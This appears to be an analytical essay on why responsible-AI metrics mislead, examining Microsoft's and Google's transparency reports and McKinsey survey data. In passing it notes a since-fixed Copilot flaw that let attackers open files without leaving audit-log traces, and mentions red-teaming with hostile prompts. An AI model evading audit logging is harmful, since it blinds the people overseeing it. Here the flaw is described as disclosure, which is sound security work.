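# How organisations measure responsible AI outcomes and why the numbers mislead

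## What a responsible AI figure can and cannot measure

Responsible AI is the effort to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial, and to make them perform as intended. This definition is close to the one in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). An organisation's responsible AI programme consists of the policies, reviews, training, testing and oversight it uses to try to keep its AI systems from causing harm. For example, a bank might compare its credit-scoring model's error rates across demographic groups before launch.

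Organisations report numbers about their responsible AI programmes to customers, investors, regulators and their own boards. Many are activity measures, which count work done, such as the nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Others give money spent, staff trained, tests passed or a maturity score, which is the organisation's own rating, on a fixed scale, of how developed its programme is. Percentages are also common. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for managing the identities and credentials under which AI systems operate, recommends tracking the share of AI identities that appear in a registry, the share that have a named owner and the share of legal duties that the firm has matched to a control.

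An outcome measure shows what happened to people or systems. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that standing panels record error and rework rates, appeals and complaints, independently of vendors' own reporting. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) recommends both kinds of measure, along with measures of repair, such as how often fixed problems recur.

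These figures can mislead when an organisation measures the wrong thing, counts an unrepresentative part of the right thing, or has a reason to make its results look better than they are.

### One hiring tool, from budget to lasting effect

A hypothetical retailer receives 20,000 job applications a year and uses an AI tool to reject 12,000 of them. Its programme has a recruiter check every rejection, tells applicants about the tool and lets them ask a person to reconsider. Stanford HAI lists all three as safeguards for this kind of screening tool. The retailer could report a figure at any of five steps.

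| Step | At the retailer | A figure it could report |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Money and people for the programme | $400,000 a year and three specialists |
| Activity | The work those people do | 250 recruiters trained, four bias tests run |
| Output | What the work directly produces | Recruiters signed off 98% of the tool's rejections |
| Outcome | What happened to applicants | 30 wrongful rejections per thousand applicants |
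| Lasting effect | What changed later, and for whom | Earnings two years on of wrongly rejected applicants, compared with similar applicants who got an interview |

Each of these steps can fail to lead to the next. The money may go to training that teaches little. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on 300 rejections an hour has a high sign-off rate without changing any decisions.

The figures also get harder to produce further down the table. The first three come from the retailer's own records. For the fourth, the retailer has to find out how many of the people it rejected were qualified, and the obvious way is to interview a random sample of them as if the tool had let them through. If 15 out of 300 turn out to be qualified, that is 5%, or about 600 of the 12,000 rejected, which gives the 30 per thousand in the table. The fifth requires following people the firm never hired. It would therefore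 not be surprising if the number in the annual report came from the top of the table.

Avedis Donabedian described the same problem in medicine in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005). He warned against separating means from ends too sharply, and described a chain in which each intermediate end is also the means to a further one. The sign-off, for example, is the purpose of the recruiters' training and also a means of reducing wrongful rejections. A firm can therefore plausibly call almost any step a "result", so a reader has to ask whether the figure describes something that happened to an applicant.

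### Construct validity

Nobody can observe fairness or safety directly, as they can a payroll. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought to computer science a vocabulary that psychologists, educationalists and political scientists had long used for this problem. The construct is what a figure is meant to represent, such as fairness. To measure it, someone has to choose observable proxies and assume how they relate to the construct. Construct validity is how well the resulting figure captures the construct. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree, and that people have to argue for it with evidence.

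They start with a person's height, where the construct gives little trouble. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

Averaging many measurements brings the result closer to the truth when the errors scatter evenly around zero. On dating websites, though, men and women both overstate their height, so averaging a million entries gives a precise but wrong answer. The same happens when a company averages the self-assessments of forty departments, if every department errs in the same direction.

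*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies this framework to the use of AI models as judges, makes the standard distinction that random errors damage reliability and systematic errors damage validity. Poor reliability is often easy to spot. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher of 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A count of trained recruiters is reliable, since any two clerks would arrive at the same total, but it is a good measure only of how many recruiters took the training.

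Validity fails in two main ways, which Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes for educational and psychological tests. A measure may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. It may also be affected by something outside the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a history exam written in very hard prose is partly a reading test, so poor readers who know their history get lower marks. Messick holds that both problems are present in every assessment, so the useful question about any figure is how serious each one is.

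The retailer could fall into the first by reporting "fair hiring" as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure whether the rejected women were qualified, whether the tool misreads the CVs of people with long illnesses, or whether anyone who appealed got a proper answer.

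The best-known case of the second failure comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest care needs in special programmes, and many of their models used the cost of a patient's care as the stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. This could happen without anyone intending it, because cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for need.

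A fall in complaints to the retailer might mean fewer wrongful rejections, or that the complaint form has become harder to find. If the retailer starts telling applicants that an AI tool screened them, complaints will probably rise because people will know there is something to complain about. The figure would then get worse even though the programme had improved.

Fairness is also hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely an American defendant is to reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both were right, but a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach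 conclude that the two sides were arguing about values while appearing to argue about mathematics. A company that publishes a fairness score without saying how it defines fairness has made the same kind of choice without telling its readers.

### Denominators and selection effects

Even a valid measure gives a misleading result when applied to the wrong set of cases. Every percentage is a share of some total, and for AI systems that total may be a list the organisation drew up itself.

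Suppose a firm's register holds 100 AI systems. Reviewers have examined 90 of them, and the firm reports that it has reviewed 90% of its AI. In fact its staff use 150 systems. The other 50 arrived as new features in software the firm already owned, or on some department's own subscription, and nobody registered or reviewed them. The true share is 90 out of 150, or 60%. It helps to split the sum into two parts:

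share of registered systems reviewed × share of systems registered = 90/100 × 100/150 = 60%

The firm has reported the share of registered systems it has reviewed as if it were the share of all its systems. Worse, this figure can fall when the firm improves its register and rise when it makes the register less complete. If the firm finds and registers the 50 missing systems, the figure drops from 90% to 60%, although its systems are as safe as before. If it removes the ten unreviewed systems from the register instead, the figure rises to 100%. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends tracking the share of AI identities in the registry, which corresponds to the share of the firm's systems that are registered. To calculate it, someone has to find the unregistered systems another way, such as through purchase records or network logs.

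The 50 missing systems are also unlikely to resemble the other 100. A selection effect is an error that arises because the cases counted differ from those left out. If reviewers found serious faults in 9 of the 90 systems they examined, applying that 10% rate to the whole firm would give 15 faulty systems. But the 60 unreviewed systems had no one checking them, and if 30% of those are faulty, there are 18 more, for a total of 27 out of 150, or 18%.

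Donabedian saw the same problem in doctors' records. A study of internists in New York had found that reviewers could judge care consistently from office files. Donabedian doubted that this would generalise, because these doctors probably kept better records than most and 61% of the original sample had dropped out.

### The missing comparison

Suppose the retailer measures wrongful rejections on a proper random sample and finds that they fell from 40 to 30 per thousand applicants in the year after it launched its programme. It would like to say that the programme prevented 10 wrongful rejections per thousand applicants.

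To credit the programme with the fall from 40 to 30 per thousand, the retailer needs to know what would have happened without it. Perhaps the vendor improved the tool that year for all its customers. If similar retailers with no programme went from 40 to 32 over the same period, the programme accounts for about 2 per thousand of the fall, and the other 8 would have happened anyway. Donabedian made this point about outcomes in medicine, where nutrition, age and the severity of the illness all affect who recovers. He concluded that outcomes are informative only in comparative studies under controlled conditions.

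Responsible AI reporting often lacks a comparison with what would have happened without the policies. In the business survey that Stanford HAI runs with the consultancy McKinsey, 25% of respondents in 2025 credited their responsible AI policies with a decrease in incidents. That was their opinion, and the survey had no way to check whether incidents would have fallen anyway.

### Goodhart's law

People also react to being measured. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The number of reviews a firm completes may be a fair sign of how seriously it takes review until managers' bonuses depend on it. Managers can then raise the number by splitting one review into three, choosing easy systems first or shortening each review, and economic models of incentives predict that many will. Some of the damage happens without bad faith, because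 managers who look at a number every month can come to treat it as the goal.

This happened in American schools with the statistical models that produced the teacher's scores of 6 and 96. Many districts used such scores to allocate resources and decide which teachers to keep. Jacobs and Wallach report that schools manipulated their scores and that the system encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

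Outcome measures can be distorted too. *The year of transparency* (Eindhoven, Wierda and colleagues, 2015) reviewed what happened when American states began to publish the results of heart treatment. In one study, 89% of interventional cardiologists said that the reporting of quality measures had influenced their decisions on whether to intervene in critically ill patients. Patients in shock were less likely to have an artery-opening procedure if they lived in a state that published results. After New York published death rates for bypass surgery, more of its sicker patients went to Ohio for the operation. Goodhart's law works here through a selection effect. The target changes which cases are counted, so a hospital's published death rate can improve while the sickest patients do worse.

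### The case for activity measures

Despite these problems, it would be a mistake for an organisation to drop activity measures and report only outcomes. The first reason is that serious harms can be rare. Suppose an AI system causes a serious harm once in every 10,000 uses, and an organisation uses it 2,000 times a year. The chance of a year with no serious harm is about 82%. If a good programme halves the risk, the chance rises to about 90%. A clean record is likely either way, so it is very weak evidence that the programme works.

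Death rates in medicine have the same problem. *Assessing the quality of care*, a 1995 editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, described a comparison of two fictional hospitals that differed widely in their use of proven heart attack treatments. Even under ideal conditions, their death rates were a poor guide to the difference in care. Slow harms are as hard to measure as rare ones. *Composite measures of quality of health care* gives the example of cancer recurrence, which takes so long to appear that measuring the care itself becomes attractive. An applicant's lost earnings also take a long time to appear.

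Donabedian proposed assessing medical care by its structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting of care, including equipment, staff qualifications and organisation. Process is what doctors do for patients, and outcome is what becomes of the patients. For the retailer, the budget and the specialists are structure, the bias tests and the recruiters' checks are process, and wrongful rejections are an outcome. Measuring process shows whether people are applying what they already know to be good practice and helps locate where things go wrong, whereas a bad outcome figure doesn't show whether the tool or the recruiters are at fault. Donabedian still regarded outcomes as the ultimate test of whether care is effective.

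Process figures can stand in for outcomes only if the process is linked to the outcome, and medical researchers have tested this link. Eindhoven and colleagues cite a study of heart attack patients in which each 10% increase in adherence to recommended care was associated with a 10% decrease in deaths in hospital. For heart failure, a large study found that none of its process measures was associated with lower mortality after 60 or 90 days. *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, a systematic review, found studies that used the same approach and reached opposite conclusions. A process figure can therefore be a good proxy for one illness and nearly useless for another, and readers cannot tell which from the figure alone. Structural measures, such as budgets and headcounts, are even less reliable, since Donabedian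 thought the relation of structure to both process and outcome was often not well established.

There is much less of this evidence for responsible AI. Stanford HAI reports that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist, and *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) notes that evaluation metrics are often absent from debates on AI policy. An organisation can still check some links itself. The retailer could slip 50 applications it knows are strong into the pile of rejections and count how many the recruiters rescue. Rescuing 45 would make a 98% sign-off rate decent evidence that few good applicants are being rejected, while rescuing only five would be evidence that recruiters are approving rejections without properly reviewing them.

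## The figures companies publish in their own reports

Microsoft promised in July 2023 to publish a report on its responsible AI programme every year. The first, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, came out in May 2024, and the company has issued three so far. Most of the figures in the 2026 report are activity measures. The table lists five of the main ones.

| Figure | Period | What it counts | What a reader would also need to know |
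|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | Cases that product teams submitted for guidance before release | How many releases there were, and how many the reviewers changed or refused |
| More than 450 Sensitive Use reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | Cases with a higher risk to people's rights, safety or life chances | What the reviewers decided |
| More than 100 red team operations | 2025 | Deliberate attacks on Microsoft's own systems by a central team | What the team found, and what product teams fixed |
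| More than 11,000 security submissions | 2025 | Reports of possible faults sent to Microsoft's security centre | How many concerned AI, and whether anyone came to harm |
| 99% of employees completed training | Latest edition of the course | Staff who finished a general course on business conduct | What they learned about AI |

The figures cover different periods, so a reader cannot combine them to work out, for example, what share of the reviewed products the red team attacked.

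### What counts as a review

Microsoft describes its figure of nearly 2,500 in three ways. In a chapter on trends, it is the number of generative AI features or products (ones that produce text, images or other content) that the company reviewed before release. In a summary of its risk management, it is the number of releases the company assessed. In its detailed explanation of the process, it is the number of cases that teams submitted for expert guidance.

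One product can produce several cases a year. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the teams behind M365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook, went back to the company's experts before every release cycle. Other teams submitted cases because they were moving an existing product to a newer model. The number of separate products is therefore probably well below 2,500.

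Submitting a case also doesn't mean that the product was released, since teams abandon products and reviewers presumably turn some down. If the 2,500 cases and the 2,500 releases were the same list, every product submitted would have been released. Microsoft more likely used the words loosely, and "nearly 2,500" is too imprecise to show a few dozen refusals.

Microsoft explained in 2025 that the "guidance" its experts give teams includes requirements as well as recommendations. It is harder to tell how closely they look at each case. Over 250 working days, 2,500 cases come to ten a day. In the latest period Microsoft also simplified the process, so an employee now answers a few factual questions about the product and an automatic system sends the team the requirements for its level of risk. The company also added quality checks. This is a sensible way to save experts' time for riskier products,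 but it means that a minor feature and a health assistant can each add one to the total.

The count for 2024 was more than 1,300, so it has almost doubled. A simpler form or a larger number of AI products could have raised it. The most flattering explanation for Microsoft is that a larger share of its AI now goes through review, but readers can't check this because the company doesn't publish how many generative AI products and features it released.

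### Refusals, delays and changes

Microsoft requires a Sensitive Use review when the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them (450) in the latest twelve months.

More than 30% of the 450 cases involved agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) or similar uses. Nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer. Of those, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences (about 28 cases) and 10% were in financial services (about 13 cases). These percentages help show where the difficult cases come from, but not what happened to any of them.

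Microsoft does not state in its 2026 report how many releases its reviewers refused, delayed or changed. It does give some rules that would lead to a refusal. For example, when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, a use in a restricted category cannot go ahead, and the team behind a customer-service agent on Microsoft's websites halts deployment if automated tests fall short of its quality bar. Microsoft does not report how often either has happened.

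Companies with very different review programmes can publish the same total if they leave out what the reviews led to. Suppose two firms each review 2,500 releases and report only that number. Reviewers at one firm change 20 releases and refuse none, while reviewers at the other change 900 and refuse 40.

A refusal count would need careful interpretation too. A low count might mean that reviewers approve everything, or that product teams know the rules and drop bad ideas before submitting them. Publishing it could also make teams slower to submit doubtful products, because a refusal would appear in the public total. A count of product changes, sorted by seriousness, would avoid most of these problems, and changing products is largely what the reviews are for.

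### Red team operations and security reports

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft reports that its AI Red Team's testing "increased 1.5x" in 2025, to more than 100 operations. That phrase could mean one and a half times the previous year's figure or two and a half times. According to the 2025 report, the team ran 67 operations in 2024, and 67 × 1.5 is about 100, so Microsoft means one and a half times.

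In 2025 Microsoft also reported that the 67 operations covered every flagship model added to Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. This is more useful than the count because it shows that the team tested every model in a defined group. The 2026 total is larger, but Microsoft doesn't make a similar statement about it, so it is unclear whether the team now covers a larger share of the company's models. Microsoft also doesn't report how many weaknesses the team found overall or how many of them product teams fixed. Its own researchers have found significant validity gaps in common red teaming metrics.

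The figure of 11,000 is the hardest to interpret. The Microsoft Security Response Center investigates possible security faults, including those that outside researchers report. It received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and Microsoft reports that more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The company doesn't say whether all the submissions were about AI. The centre handles faults in every kind of Microsoft product, which suggests that some weren't. But Microsoft also lists malicious use and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the most frequent subjects of "these submissions", which suggests that the figure covers only AI. If it does, about 5% of the submissions were serious enough to escalate. If it covers all of Microsoft's software, it measures the centre's workload and is almost no use for judging AI.

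Microsoft also publishes a chart of cases by type. The largest group, 28.0%, were "not a vulnerability". Another 7.4% were "not a safety harm", and in 4.5% staff could not reproduce the problem. About 40% of the cases therefore fell outside the centre's criteria or could not be reproduced. Information disclosure made up 21.3% and "AI-derived harm" 13.0%.

The total behind these percentages is also uncertain. The smallest group in the chart is 0.1%, and a single case rounds to 0.1% only if the chart covers at least 667 cases. Either "more than 600" means nearly 700 or the chart uses some other total. Microsoft warns in an endnote that the data are noisy and that readers should treat the results as directional. The warning is fair, but reporting percentages to one decimal place suggests more precision than that.

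Even a perfect version of this chart would count reports of faults, not people harmed. A researcher who shows how to make a chatbot give dangerous advice might file a case of AI-derived harm even though nobody has followed the advice. The number of people harmed could therefore be much lower than the number of cases, but it could also be much higher, because people who get bad advice from a chatbot rarely write to a security centre.

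### Training and outreach

The 99% figure has appeared in all three of Microsoft's reports, with small changes in what it describes. In 2024 it was the share of employees who had completed the responsible AI module in their annual training on business conduct. In 2025 it was the share who had completed the whole course, called Trust Code, which included some training on responsible AI. In 2026 it was again the share who had completed the course, with responsible AI as one of the most prominent topics.

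The completion figure for a compulsory course mostly shows that Microsoft can get its employees to take it. The figure has no room to rise, so it would look the same if the material on AI became much better or much worse. Maginative's *Microsoft Releases First Annual Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a trade-press summary of the first report, calls the module "mandatory responsible AI training", which makes it sound like a separate course.

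Attendance figures are a little more informative, because staff can choose whether to go. In 2024, seven responsible AI sessions in one of Microsoft's internal learning series drew 6,798 attendees, or about 970 each. Since January 2026, a similar programme has held more than 45 sessions for more than 4,000 attendees, or about 90 each. Reaching fewer people might be a step back, but the smaller sessions might teach better, since people can ask questions in a group of 90. The attendance totals don't show which is true, or whether training changes what people do at work. Workshops on finding weak points in agents drew more than 3,000 engineers, and that figure is more informative than the 99% because these people had a use for the skill.

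The largest count in the 2026 report, more than 1 billion advert impressions, is one of the least informative. Microsoft gave free advertising to a guide that helps older adults understand AI and avoid scams, and each impression is one display of an advert to one person, who may not have looked at it. The charity behind the guide also opened an online hub about scams, and more than 3,000 people took part in its training sessions in the first month. That figure is more informative because it counts people who attended.

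### Case studies and measured results

Some of Microsoft's figures do describe results, and the best are in its 2025 report. Testers found that Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model that accepts speech, guessed sensitive attributes from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts, most often personality or country of origin. The rate fell to 0.4% after the team added a safety message, a standing instruction telling the model not to do this. This is far better evidence than a count of reviews because it measures a specific behaviour before and after a fix. However, the test prompts are not real conversations. Microsoft also released the model openly, so a developer who leaves out the safety message will probably get a rate closer to 27%.

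The same report has a weaker result for the earlier Phi-3 models, which produced 75% less harmful content on average after several rounds of testing and retraining. The report gives no starting rate, so harmful content could have fallen from 40% of outputs to 10%, or from 4% to 1%.

Microsoft also tracked the use of Smart Impression, a product that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report for a radiologist to check. By the end of its public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. These rates come from real work, but they don't measure accuracy, because a tired radiologist can approve a wrong draft, much as the retailer's recruiters could approve a wrong rejection.

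The 2026 case studies are better at showing what teams did. The most detailed covers MAI-Image-1, an image generator. Microsoft's team first tested it without filters and found that it could produce some harmful images. The team then switched on filters for prompts and pictures, ran a set of hostile prompts, added detectors for the remaining borderline cases, and tested again on a public benchmark. It also found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children when the user hadn't asked for any. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. This is good evidence that testing changed the product, and Microsoft is open about the drawback.

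A review also changed Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. The product team and the company's responsible AI office worried that users would leave out important details. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluated it. Microsoft doesn't give their scores or say how often the product asks the right question.

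Microsoft mostly describes its 2026 safety results in words, without giving rates or scores. The filters on MAI-Image-1 showed "strong baseline performance". Staff looked at more than 2,000 pictures from its successor, MAI-Image-2, and judged "only a very small number" potentially harmful. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but Microsoft doesn't say what it was higher than. The percentages in the case studies are mostly about speed and uptake. Human resources teams handled 20% more cases after they started using Copilot, and 72% of their advisers used it each month.

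Microsoft does state one safety result exactly. In the tests of MAI-Image-2, the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. How reassuring this is depends on how many times testers tried, which the company leaves out. There is a standard rule of thumb for a test in which every attempt fails:

highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 / number of attempts (with 95% confidence)

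With 2,000 attempts, the true rate of harmful pictures getting through would probably be below 0.15%, but with 60 it could be as high as 5%.

The 2026 case studies also have a selection effect, because they cover only products that were later released. A company is unlikely to write about products it abandoned, but leaving them out means readers never see a review that ended in a refusal.

One passage does describe a failure that outside researchers found. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, which records activity across a customer's Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft had captured the activity in a separate system, where it searched more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm to customers or of confirmed exploitation. It also fixed the fault. Outsiders can't repeat the search, so readers have to trust the result, but they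 do learn what went wrong and how Microsoft looked for victims.

The most striking outcome figure in the report is the fall in the poverty rate of Quincy, Washington, from 29.4% to 13.1% since Microsoft opened a data centre there. The figure has little to do with AI systems. Microsoft, which broke ground on the site 20 years ago, presents it as an example of its approach to local communities. The data centre employs about 400 people and has added to the town's tax base, so it may well have helped, but the company doesn't compare Quincy with similar towns.

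### What changed between the reports

Because Microsoft has published several reports, readers can see which figures it keeps.

| Subject | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Business conduct course | 99% completed | 99% completed |
| Generative AI cases | More than 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| Sensitive Use cases | 77% used generative AI | More than 450, over 30% involving agents |
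| Red team operations | 67 in 2024 | More than 100 in 2025 |
| Tools for customers | 30 tools with more than 155 features | No total |
| Incidents | None from malfunction or benign use in 2024 | More than 600 escalated cases in 2025, with no similar statement |

Microsoft still reports its activity counts, and they have grown. It changed the period for its review count from the calendar year to July through June, so neither total includes cases from the first half of 2025. In 2025 Microsoft gave a percentage for Sensitive Uses without a total beside it. In 2026 it gives a total, which is an improvement, but it has replaced the share of cases that used generative AI with the share involving agents. Each percentage tracks whatever was new that year, and readers can't follow either from one report to the next.

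Microsoft reported in 2024 that its responsible AI community, the staff who carry out its programme across the company, had grown from 350 to more than 400 members in six months. The governance chapters of its later reports describe how the community works but no longer give its size.

The largest loss is the statement about incidents, which has no equivalent in Microsoft's 2026 report. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that no "incident-level events" in 2024 came from AI systems malfunctioning or from problems during benign use, and that every incident involved someone trying to misuse its products. It didn't say how many incidents there were, and the statement covered only events that reached its response teams and that those teams classed as incidents. An ordinary user who got a wrong answer about a medicine might never have reported it. Still, this was a claim about harm that Microsoft could have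 repeated or corrected a year later.

### Google and the Hiroshima process

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for ways people might misuse Google's systems, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That is more than three times Microsoft's 100 operations, but the comparison means very little because an "exercise" and an "operation" may be quite different amounts of work. If an exercise took a day and an operation took a month, Microsoft would have done far more testing.

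Google's description of its launch reviews doesn't include how many launches were reviewed or rejected. A forum at Google DeepMind, its AI research laboratory, approves new models, while central expert reviews and several other forums cover applications.

Google is more forthcoming about a single model, Gemini 3. It tested the model against thresholds at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without safeguards, and published a separate report with the results and its reasons for judging the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms such as Apollo Research. This is better disclosure than a total of 350 exercises because an outside expert can read Google's reasons and disagree with them.

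Companies also structure their reports as they like, which makes them hard to compare. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) followed the four functions of a US government framework (govern, map, measure and manage), as Microsoft's reports do. A year later, Google used its own seven-layer structure.

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023, is one attempt at a common format. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs its reporting framework, and companies submit answers voluntarily. In Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, the company divides the uses of AI that call for extra care into three classes:

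- Restricted uses face specific limits, usually on development or deployment.
- Sensitive uses require teams to notify the company's Office of Responsible AI and take additional steps.
- Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid.

These definitions help a reader understand the 450 Sensitive Use reviews. But they only describe the rules, and a company that often ignored its rules could submit the same text. The OECD-led group behind the framework released a second version in May 2026, which covers agents, and Microsoft reports that more than 50 organisations have pledged to submit a report under it. Their answers will be easier to compare because the questions are the same, but they will be no more likely to be true.

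### Evidence that a process exists

A company's own report is decent evidence that it has a process and of roughly how large the process is. Microsoft publishes the criteria for a Sensitive Use review and describes particular reviews in detail. It would also be reckless for Microsoft to invent 2,500 cases, because the employees who handle them know the real number. This evidence helps a customer choose between a supplier with such a process and one that shows no sign of having one.

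Microsoft also holds certificates for nine products, up from the two it named in 2025, under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An independent body has to confirm that the company applies the standard, so the certificates are stronger evidence than Microsoft's word. But they too concern how the company manages risk, so a product from a certified company can still give bad medical advice.

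Self-published figures are much weaker evidence that the review process prevents harm. The company chooses what to count, which months to cover and which products to write about. To support a claim about harm, Microsoft would have to publish its reviewers' decisions and what happened to users afterwards, ideally for all its products or a random sample of them.

Published advice doesn't always tell companies to measure how their AI affects people. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends three percentages, all of which describe a firm's own records and controls. A firm could register every AI identity, name an owner for each and match every legal duty to a control in a year when its error rate doubled. *Real-World AI Evaluation* recommends measuring error rates, appeals and complaints, which are closer to what people experience.

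## Company surveys and incident counts

Microsoft's and Google's reports each describe one company. Evidence about companies in general usually comes from surveys of managers and public databases of AI incidents. Both are much broader than a company report, but their results depend heavily on who answers the surveys and what counts as an incident.

### The McKinsey survey and its maturity score

Stanford HAI and McKinsey have run their business survey twice. The 2024 survey had 759 respondents, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that they came from 38 countries and worked in fields ranging from law and finance to engineering.

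About 500 organisations answered the next survey, between December 2025 and January 2026. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes the respondents as people directly responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. Stanford HAI calls this the 2025 survey and McKinsey calls it the 2026 one, so the same results appear under two years.

McKinsey uses the answers to place each organisation on a four-level scale of maturity.

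| Level | What the organisation has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Developed basic responsible AI practices |
| 2 | Begun to integrate them into the organisation |
| 3 | Put all the necessary practices in place |
| 4 | Made comprehensive, proactive practices fully operational |

In 2024 McKinsey's score covered four dimensions (strategy, risk management, data and technology, and the operating model), which were divided into 21 smaller topics. In 2025 McKinsey replaced the operating model with "governance" and added a fifth dimension for the control of AI agents. McKinsey doesn't explain in either article how much weight each dimension gets.

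The 2025 respondents probably know their programmes better than a finance manager would, but many of them are also assessing their own work. Senior managers may not know the subject very well. The accountancy and consulting firm EY asked executives to match the right controls to five AI risks. *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that only 12% got all five right, and that chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY decided which answers were correct, so some of the wrong ones may be defensible, but this is still a poor result for people whose answers are the main evidence in these surveys.

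### Comparing 2.0 with 2.3

The average score rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference between two samples of this size is only about 0.1. But the two groups of organisations may differ, which is a bigger problem.

Suppose large firms score 2.6 and small firms 1.6, and neither group improves. If 40% of respondents come from large firms one year, the average is 2.0. If 70% do the next year, the average rises to 2.3 only because the mix of respondents changed.

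Stanford HAI publishes scores by region, and they rose in every region, from 0.1 in North America to 0.4 in Latin America. So a larger share of respondents from high-scoring regions can't explain the whole rise, though a change in the size or type of firms surveyed within each region could. McKinsey gave the United States an average of 2.4 in the 2024 survey, but Stanford HAI's chart gives North America 2.1 for the same year. Either the other North American respondents scored far below the American ones, or the two organisations calculated the averages differently.

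The new dimension for AI agents probably matters less. Only about 30% of organisations reach level 3 or above on it, which may have held the average down, but McKinsey reports about the same share for strategy and governance. If all five dimensions count equally, the new one would have to score half a point below the average of the other four to lower the overall average by 0.1. McKinsey could settle much of this by publishing the 2025 average without the new dimension, along with separate results for any organisations that answered both times.

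The average also doesn't show what kind of progress firms are making. A separate survey by Stanford researchers and the consultancy Accenture gave firms one score for organisational maturity, such as support from the chief executive, and another for operational maturity, such as reducing bias and testing systems against attack. Stanford HAI reports that organisational maturity advanced notably between 2024 and 2025 while operational maturity lagged. A firm can therefore raise a combined score mostly through organisational changes, such as meetings and policies.

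McKinsey's finding that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI score higher is partly circular, because governance is one of the things the score measures. Organisations that give clear ownership to a specialist governance role or an internal audit and ethics team average 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable function average 1.8. McKinsey presents this as evidence that explicit ownership matters, and it may be right, but an organisation with a clear owner probably scores higher by definition.

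### Nineteen firms in both years

In both surveys, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. The question used the OECD's definition, which requires that an AI system led to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. Among the organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five in the past year rose from 30% to 50%. Stanford HAI describes this as an increase in the number of incidents, but McKinsey, writing about the same survey, states that the number stayed the same.

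The percentages look more dramatic than the small counts behind them. Eight per cent of 759 is about 61 organisations, and 8% of 500 is 40. If McKinsey didn't weight the answers, each published percentage must come from a whole number of organisations, and the only totals near 61 and 40 that fit all the published shares would be 64 and 38. The same totals also fit the published shares for a separate question about how well organisations responded to their incidents.

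| Incidents in the past year | 2024 survey: 64 organisations | 2025 survey: 38 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 27 (42%) | 11 (29%) |
| 3–5 | 19 (30%) | 19 (50%) |
| 6–9 | 8 (13%) | 5 (13%) |
| 10 or more | 7 (11%) | 3 (8%) |
| Unknown | 3 (5%) | 0 (0%) |

In each survey, 19 organisations had three to five incidents. Their share of all organisations with incidents rose because that total fell from 64 to 38, mostly because fewer organisations had only one or two incidents. The 2025 survey also had fewer respondents, so the 19 made up about 3.8% of everyone surveyed, up from 2.5%.

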